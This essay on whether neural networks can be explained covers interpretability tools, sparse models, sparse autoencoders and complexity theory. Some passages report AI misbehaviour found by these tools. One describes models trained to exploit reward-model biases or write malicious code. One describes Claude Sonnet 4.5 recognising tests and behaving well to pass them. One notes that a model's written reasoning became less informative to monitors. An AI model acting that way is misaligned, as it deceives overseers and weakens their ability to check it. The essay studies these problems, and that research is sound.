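The Jacobian lens has already helped to detect problems. In a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in the programs that graded it, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but the researchers had given both models their faults and knew what to look for, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody expects.

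Another result suggests that testing a model by its answers alone can miss harmful behaviour. During safety tests of some models, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the patterns linked to those words, the models sometimes behaved in harmful ways that they had not shown before.

As of October 2026, Anthropic has less than three months left if "by 2027" means by the start of that year, and nearly fifteen if it means by the end. Its published methods fall well short of reliably detecting most problems. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 of a "very significant likelihood" that their methods would miss computations important for safety, and Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures its subject only approximately and incompletely. It will also be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target, because showing that a method detects most problems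 requires a good estimate of how many it has missed.

### Models built to be readable

The other engineering approach is to stop using models that need this kind of investigation. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019. She mainly criticised training a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and presenting it as an explanation. She argued that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell whether a particular case is among the other 10 per cent.

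Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Like Wiener's white boxes, ProPublica's model could copy the results without working in the same way. The same worry applies to the replacement model in the Dallas study, which is also a copy. The swaps matter so much because the researchers carried them out on Claude itself rather than on the copy.

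Rudin also called it a myth that a readable model must always be less accurate. She reported that a model with just three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, she found that the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team far more than the choice of algorithm, because it led them to errors in the data.

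She therefore proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises this rule and predicts that it would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or the date of a cable's last inspection. Photographs and text are different because a single pixel or word means little by itself. She accepted that deep learning had a large advantage with images, but thought developers could make image models at least partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that a court needs a black box, but it does not show that anyone can build an interpretable chatbot.

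### A network that is mostly zeros

OpenAI has tried to build a small readable language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, using a design similar to GPT-2, a 2019 language model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and less opportunity to mix several concepts.

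The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. To do this, they froze as many of the other parts as possible at their average values. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later, an attention step uses the first signal to find where the quotation began and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. The model could still do the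 task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but did very badly when they removed only the circuit.

Researchers used their explanation of another circuit to correctly predict how a model would fail. The model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. The researchers found that it averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would treat a list inside another as an ordinary one. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Testers who can't look inside a model struggle to find counterexamples like this.

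These are two of the three circuits that the researchers studied by hand. They chose all three because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined how much of the rest of such a model people can understand, taking one weight at a time (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026). They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text this changed the model's predictions. Then they had an AI system write a short rule describing those places, such as "after a quotation mark, when the next item is a word".

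To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's average error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error to 2.09, 10 per cent of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the lower of 80 per cent and 100 − 10 = 90 per cent. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75 per cent and apply to no more than half of the text.

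Many rules that passed on the text they came from failed on new text. This table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed, first on the original text and then reliably over ten new samples:

| Model | Original text | New samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
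| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better, and the fairest comparison is between the two models that share a design and were trained on the same stories. Still, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights that the study sampled in OpenAI's model did not reliably pass. Even a rule that passes describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it contributes. Fifteen months after Amodei set out his target, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that people are "still far from understanding" how large language models work.

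### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves on both counts, but the researchers have so far had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. By contrast, a court can use Rudin's three rules without losing accuracy.

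Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't expect to build a leading model this way. They would like to make readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for mechanisms that larger, dense models might share. They have also begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they edited the part of a sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, so that it recorded a single mark instead of a double one, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark.

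OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet". Engineers know how to work on making training more efficient and building better bridges between sparse and dense models. But Gao and colleagues also raise the possibility that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and greater efficiency would not help with that.

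## Do the tools for reading networks give one reliable explanation?

Gao and colleagues worked out how their sparse model closes a quotation, but they had no known design to check the circuit against, because nobody had designed it. One way to judge a method of explaining machines is to try it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying the methods that neuroscientists use on brains to a microprocessor.

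### A chip with an answer key

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and mapped its 3,510 transistors (electrically controlled switches) and their connections. A simulation based on this map could run the original games and let Jonas and Kording record or change any transistor. They used the opening seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three kinds of behaviour.

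Computer science students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would produce a description like this.

In one experiment, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors do simple jobs such as adding, and a game depends on whichever of them it happens to use in its opening seconds, so no transistor is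 specialised for Donkey Kong or any other game. But a neuroscientist who found 186 such cells in a brain might well say that they specialised in one behaviour.

Other methods gave similarly mixed results:

| Method | What it suggested | What the engineers know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider circuitry |
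| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five published examples relates directly to brightness |
| Average the activity over a region | Regions have rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator (a store for results), but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
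| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

The methods found real structure in the chip, but none came close to the description of it that students learn, even though Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip and about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second of simulation. This weakens the argument that AI researchers will succeed because they can see and change every part of a network.

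Jonas and Kording blamed the methods rather than the chip. They thought their experiments would have told them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and that someone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. AI researchers can choose a network's inputs freely, which helps them control their experiments. Knowing what to search for is harder for them, because engineers put adders in the chip on purpose, while nobody knows in advance what a trained network contains.

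### 45,702 explanations of one small network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values for its adjustable numbers fits the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a given behaviour meeting the standards interpretability researchers set.

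Researchers trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit in it. They then applied two methods that others use on larger networks.

Some researchers find a circuit before they interpret it, as Gao and colleagues did. Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits, each of which could do the task perfectly on its own. They then looked for ways to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates fitted together from the inputs to the output. The circuits had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

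Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They usually test it by replacing the activations they think represent an intermediate step, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they made Claude answer "Sacramento". Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to activations in the network.

Algorithms for this task can differ a lot. One checks whether at least one input is 1, then rules out the case where both are. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either. A successful swap is good evidence that a network contains something that behaves like a given step, but it does not rule out a rival algorithm that would also pass.

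### Relabelling or real disagreement?

Ashby accepted that an experimenter could identify a machine only up to a relabelling of its states. Méloux and colleagues did not count relabellings such as swapping 0 and 1, so the rival explanations must differ in some other way. A smaller network shows how this can happen:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₃ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)
y = ½(1 + h₁ − 3h₂ − h₃)

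| Number of inputs that are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h₂ clearly detects two 1s and h₃ detects the absence of 1s, but h₁ can be interpreted in two ways. One researcher counts any value above 0 as "on" and reports that h₁ detects at least one 1, so the output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. His colleague counts only values above 1 as "on" and reports that h₁ detects two 1s, so h₁ duplicates h₂ and the output is 1 when all three units are off. Both accounts give the correct output for every row, and no relabeling would turn one into the other.

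Both researchers agree that h₁ is the number of inputs that are 1. They disagree because each describes a unit with three values as if it had two. In Ashby's terms, they have merged the states of the same machine in different ways.

Shannon's relay circuits showed that behaviour does not determine the wiring. The developers of a neural network know its wiring, but a similar uncertainty arises when someone tries to summarise it in simpler terms, because more than one summary can fit. Researchers can avoid this problem in a network of three units by sticking to the arithmetic, but they need a summary for a network with billions of weights because nobody can follow that much arithmetic.

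Some of the 85 circuits may be parts of one explanation rather than rivals. A network can do the same job in two ways at once, as Claude apparently did when it reached "Austin" both through Texas and by a memorised shortcut. Each route might pass as a complete circuit if a researcher removed the other, but the correct explanation would include both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers must also justify what an explanation leaves out. Gao and colleagues partly did this by testing their model without the circuit. A stricter standard would probably shorten the list, but it is unclear by how much. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

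### Does the problem shrink in larger networks?

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with between two and five units in each middle layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they ignored circuits that used most of the network. The median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match.

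When the researchers instead kept the size fixed and taught a network several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, and then stopped changing significantly. They had expected the fall, because a network that does more has less room for redundant parts. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more, so it is hard to say whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

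The researchers also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 in its last few layers. If its earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. This network is much smaller than a language model, but Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at a larger scale should show why.

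They also consider whether having more than one explanation matters. Physicists can describe the same mechanics with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which seem to be about different things but make identical predictions, and this does no harm. Every explanation of the small network gives the same output for each of its four possible inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them.

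Two explanations of a language model could agree on every prompt that researchers have tried and disagree on the next one, as two machines can in Moore's argument. A further test can then separate them, if somebody thinks of it. If two explanations agree about every possible input and every possible change to the activations, a developer has no practical reason to choose between them. She should worry about explanations that disagree on cases she cares about but has not tested.

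### Einstein in pieces

To trace a circuit in a language model, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. Many hoped that sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time, would find the right parts if they were big enough. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They called a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete, and made up of features that don't split into simpler ones.

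The researchers compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a newer Google model. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations more accurately. Some features reduced accuracy because the smaller autoencoder already had something similar. Others improved it, so they carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed. The autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". When that feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29.

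A larger autoencoder is not always better, because it can combine properties that the network handles separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The penalty on using many features at once favours the nine combinations, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

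To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a first one. The second had only 2,304 features and rebuilt each original feature from about four of them. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the feature for rugby into sport, Ireland and words that start with R. When the researchers gave an AI model descriptions of the pieces and asked which of five original features they came from, it chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

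The pieces accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original features, so "famous", "German", "scientist" and "capital E" don't fully describe the Einstein feature. The study also covered only two fairly small models. Still, the lists differ in more than the names they give the same parts. A small autoencoder leaves things out, and whether a network treats "blue square" as one thing or two is a question about how it works. An attribution graph's answer depends on which dictionary the researchers trained, because the graph's points are features from that dictionary. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task.

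### A practical test

An imperfect list of features could still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once focused both of its main goals on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported on their attempt to use them to spot harmful requests to a chatbot.

The researchers compared these tools with a much simpler one, a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights come from training on requests that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar requests, but they thought a detector with only a few meaningful features would do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

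They trained both on 4,046 requests, some of which contained "jailbreaks", pieces of text that trick a model into complying. They then tested both on 3,850 requests from other sources, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests were harmless but looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored more than 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar requests, where guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Detectors with about 20 features fitted those examples but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. A probe using the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations was also less accurate, which suggests that the autoencoder discarded relevant information.

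Autoencoders did help expose flaws in the data. Early on, a feature for question marks was one of the best at separating the two sets of requests, and the researchers found in the data that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

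The linear probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly without explaining what it is or how the model recognises it. This is encouraging for Anthropic's detection target, but it also shows that a developer can detect something in a network without being able to explain it. Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features failed. The autoencoders may have missed the model's concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. They gave research on autoencoders a lower priority but did not abandon it. Other researchers have continued to examine autoencoders in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares them with random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) examines features that mix meanings or duplicate one another.

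### The case against looking for mechanisms

Two months after the DeepMind results, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-author Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the whole approach was a mistake. In their view, an AI model is like the weather. It has a vast number of parts with weak, tangled effects on one another, and meteorologists do not forecast rain by following molecules. They call it "an assumption" that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp.

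They also think explanations will fail where people need them most. A model fills terabytes, and a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, so any explanation must leave out nearly everything. It will first omit the odd cases that fit no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from research on these tools "roughly nonexistent" and list several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but researchers found a different pattern when they tried another collection of text. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that did one task, but those parts did it less well when the format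 of the question changed slightly.

That judgment was harsh even in May 2025, because the Dallas experiment had already been done, and Gao and colleagues later predicted a model's mistakes from its circuit. But the point about odd cases has held up well, since most of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for individual weights failed on new text.

The comparison with the weather does not rule out explanation, since meteorologists can explain a storm in terms of pressure and moist air. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept this and want researchers to study patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks has used in his own work. This may be a better place to start, but it probably still allows rival explanations, because several patterns could separate honest answers from dishonest ones equally well.

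By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, researchers have a principled way to reject poor explanations, though two good ones could still fit the model equally well.

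### Useful rather than complete

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest method first. It regretted having judged autoencoders in 2024 by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used, because nobody knew how accurate they needed to be.

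*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in the company's usual tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. A team under Jack Lindsey found a pattern of activations linked to this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

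The researchers needed only a change that would expose the behaviour, not a full account of how Claude recognises a test or proof that their account was the only correct one. Their method was also close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended, since they worked with a pattern across many neurons rather than tracing a circuit. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complicated ones.

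Some people think the team has given up too much. One reader replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who demand a visible payoff may miss the most important discoveries. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a tool that puts a model's activations into words may describe thoughts the model never had. The tool could do this and still score well on a stand-in task.

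The change of approach is weaker evidence for a fundamental limit than it may seem. In his introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, the podcast host Robert Wiblin writes that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to release AI systems as capable as people. His prediction is about whether the work can be finished in time. The team says it cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and money.

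### A moving target

An explanation of a neural network may be out of date within a year, whereas the explanation that geneticists found in 1990 for Mendel's wrinkled peas still holds. An autoencoder's features describe one model at one point in its calculation, so developers have to train a new autoencoder when the model changes. Even for a single model, the results depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on ordinary text were worse at spotting harmful requests than ones with extra training on conversations.

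Methods may stay useful longer than the explanations they produce. The Jacobian lens, for example, worked on several Claude models. It uses the model's own vocabulary, so researchers don't have to choose how many features to look for. That avoids one source of rival explanations, but only for concepts that match a single item in the vocabulary.

Older ways of checking models can also become less reliable as models grow more capable, which happened when Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less informative to monitors. Developers could read that reasoning without examining the network's internals, so they will depend more on tools that read activations as it becomes less informative.

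## Are some systems too complex for a short explanation?

A tool can find a short explanation of a neural network only if the network has one. Gao and colleagues raised the possibility that more capable models do not, and mathematicians have an exact way to state that worry. A system is irreducibly complex, in the sense that matters here, if no description of it is much shorter than the system itself or a full record of its behaviour. (Supporters of intelligent design use the same phrase for organs that they think could not have evolved in stages, which is an unrelated claim.)

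### The shortest program

The usual measure of how short a description can be is Kolmogorov complexity, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object and then stops:

K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x

Here *x* is the object, *U* is a computer that can run any program, *p* is a program and |p| is its length.

The million-digit string 010101… has low complexity because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a program of a few lines can print them too. For a million real coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that lists every result.

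A description that is short in one programming language may be longer in another, but only by a limited amount. A machine that runs only C can still run a Python program if it has a Python interpreter written in C. The shortest C program that produces a given string is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of that interpreter. This length is the same for every string, so it can be large compared with a short string but is negligible compared with a very long one.

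Most strings have no short description, and the proof is a matter of counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten a string by more than *k* bits, someone needs a program of at most n − k − 1 bits, and the number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

Each program outputs at most one string, so these programs produce fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings, which is fewer than 1 in 2ᵏ. For example, fewer than 1 string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million has a program that saves more than 20.

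Nearly every possible string is therefore irreducibly complex, but the strings people care about are not a random sample of all possible strings. For example, an ordinary compression program shrinks an English novel to less than half its size, because some letters and words are much more common than others.

### Nobody can prove it of a large object

In the 1970s, Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematicians can almost never prove that a string of a million bits has no shorter program that produces it, even when years of effort have failed to find one.

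His argument uses a program that goes through every possible proof from a fixed set of axioms, starting with the shortest. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "string *x* has a complexity greater than *L*", and prints *x*. The program has to contain the axioms, a procedure for checking proofs and the number *L*. Suppose the axioms and the checker take 100,000 bits, and *L* is a million, which takes another 20 bits to write down. If the program found such a proof, it would print a string that supposedly needs a program of more than a million bits, even though the program itself is only 100,020 bits long. So if the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists and the search never ends.

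Mathematicians can therefore prove that nearly all million-bit strings are irreducibly complex, but they can't prove it of any particular one. Stronger axioms don't help much, since they raise the limit only by about as much as they lengthen the program.

The same argument applies to the function that a neural network computes. We can prove that a network has a short description by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. The claim that a particular large model has no description shorter than a gigabyte may be true, but it has to rest on evidence other than proof.

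### Von Neumann's triangles

Before Chaitin's proof, John von Neumann conjectured in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, that a sufficiently complex object might be its own simplest description.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simplified neurons can carry out anything that a person can define completely in words. Von Neumann wondered whether the definition in words would always be simpler than the network. It is easy to explain how to recognise a neatly drawn triangle, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have gaps or consist only of shading, and each addition makes the explanation longer. He thought the simplest full account of what people see as alike might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

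Image classifiers fit this suggestion quite well. Nobody has written rules for recognising a cat in a photograph that work as reliably as a list of several million weights, though such rules may exist and be hard to find. In the brain, the wiring that people inherit must have a much shorter description than a list of its connections. The human genome holds about six billion bits, and the brain has around 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, the genome is some 16,000 times too short to list them all. The rest of the wiring comes from experience and chance, and may need a far longer description.

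### Short rules with long consequences

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), that all change colour together in steps. In the simplest kind, called elementary, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Rule 30 is this one:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
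| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next colour of centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single black cell, it gives:

| Step | Row | Middle cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

Under rule 128, by contrast, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. A solid block of 101 black cells then loses one cell at each end at every step, so after *t* steps it has 101 − 2t cells left. This formula shows that the block will vanish at step 51, without anyone running the automaton. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the middle cell of rule 30. To find its colour at step one million, people run the rule a million times, which takes about a trillion cell updates.

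Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls a process like this computationally irreducible, meaning that finding out what it will do takes roughly as much computation as the process itself performs. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. A scientist's predictions are computations too, and Wolfram holds that they are at most as sophisticated as the computations in the system, so the scientist can't systematically jump ahead of it. The principle is a hypothesis drawn from many computer experiments, and nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible.

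Rule 30 also shows that Wolfram's irreducibility is different from having no short description. The millionth row contains about two million cells, but its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because the table above and the instruction "run this a million times" are enough to produce it. Kolmogorov's measure ignores how long a program takes to run, and as far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut for computing Rule 30's rows.

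Wolfram tested whether machine learning could find a short explanation for another automaton, whose patterns are partly simple and partly complicated. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples. He showed it the top half of each pattern and had it predict the rest. The network usually got the simple parts right and the complicated parts only vaguely right, and more training helped less and less.

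That experiment concerns what networks can predict, while the black box problem concerns what people can explain about them. According to Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Wolfram argues that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. This is plausible as a general tendency, because training selects whatever computation works, whether or not a person can follow it. But it doesn't hold for every task, since Rudin found three rules that predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS.

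It is less clear that irreducibility stops anyone from explaining a network. If a doctor wants to know how her skin classifier will label a photograph, she can run it and find out in under a second. Irreducibility would only prevent her from getting the answer with much less computation, which she doesn't need. If she wants to know whether a ruler in the picture affected the label, she can cover the ruler and run the classifier again. Irreducibility becomes an obstacle when a question covers too many runs to carry out, such as what a model will do over months of unsupervised work or how it will respond to every possible prompt.

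Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects people can predict with limited effort. He says science mostly works within these pockets. So even on his account, a network could be irreducible as a whole, and a doctor's question about it could still have a simple answer.

### The Complexity Gap Theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that there is a mathematical limit on explaining AI. It treats an AI system as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a function *g* that approximates *f* and is simple enough for people to understand. The Complexity Gap Theorem states that if *g* is significantly simpler than *f*, their outputs differ for at least one input.

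The proof is by contradiction. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then *f* could not be more complex than *g*, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

This theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity, and it applies to lifts and thermostats as much as to neural networks. It also guarantees only that a shorter description will disagree with the system in at least one case, so it doesn't distinguish a near-perfect description from a useless one. For example, a full description of the box with the 40-digit code must, for a typical code, include the code, which takes about 40 bits. The description "The lamp never lights" leaves out those 40 bits and is wrong for only one of the 1.1 trillion possible codes.

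Rao has a stronger result about completely random functions, but it holds only for much shorter explanations than Rao claims. Suppose a system answers "yes" or "no" to inputs of 20 bits, and a coin toss decided each of its 1,048,576 answers. Rao claims that, with near certainty, every explanation even slightly shorter than the whole list of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could copy the first 60 per cent of the list and give "no" for the rest. It would be wrong for about half of the remaining 40 per cent, or about 20 per cent of all inputs. Rao's proof multiplies the number of short explanations by the chance that a given one does well by luck, and this works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the list. Even so, 180,000 bits of explanation would almost certainly not be enough to get three-quarters of the answers right.

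However, trained networks are not random in this way. If coin tosses had decided which marks were malignant, training on old photographs would not help a classifier with new ones. A classifier that does well on new photographs must therefore have learned some regularity, even if it is only that dermatologists put rulers next to worrying marks.

Rao also argues from the number of inputs. One way to explain a smooth function, whose output changes only gradually with its inputs, is to divide the range of each input into steps and write down one output for each combination. With ten steps, two inputs give 100 combinations and ten inputs give ten billion. A small photograph with 10,000 pixels gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This shows that one method of explanation becomes impractical, but there may be others. Rao offers a theorem to show that the growth is unavoidable for every smooth function, but this can't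 be right as stated. A function that always outputs 0 is smooth, and anyone can explain it in a few words however many inputs it has. At most, the theorem could apply to the most difficult smooth functions.

Rao also sees reason for optimism because real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, look like static rather than skin. If inputs with 1,000 numbers vary in only about ten independent ways, the length of the explanation grows with the tenth power of the accuracy instead of the thousandth power.

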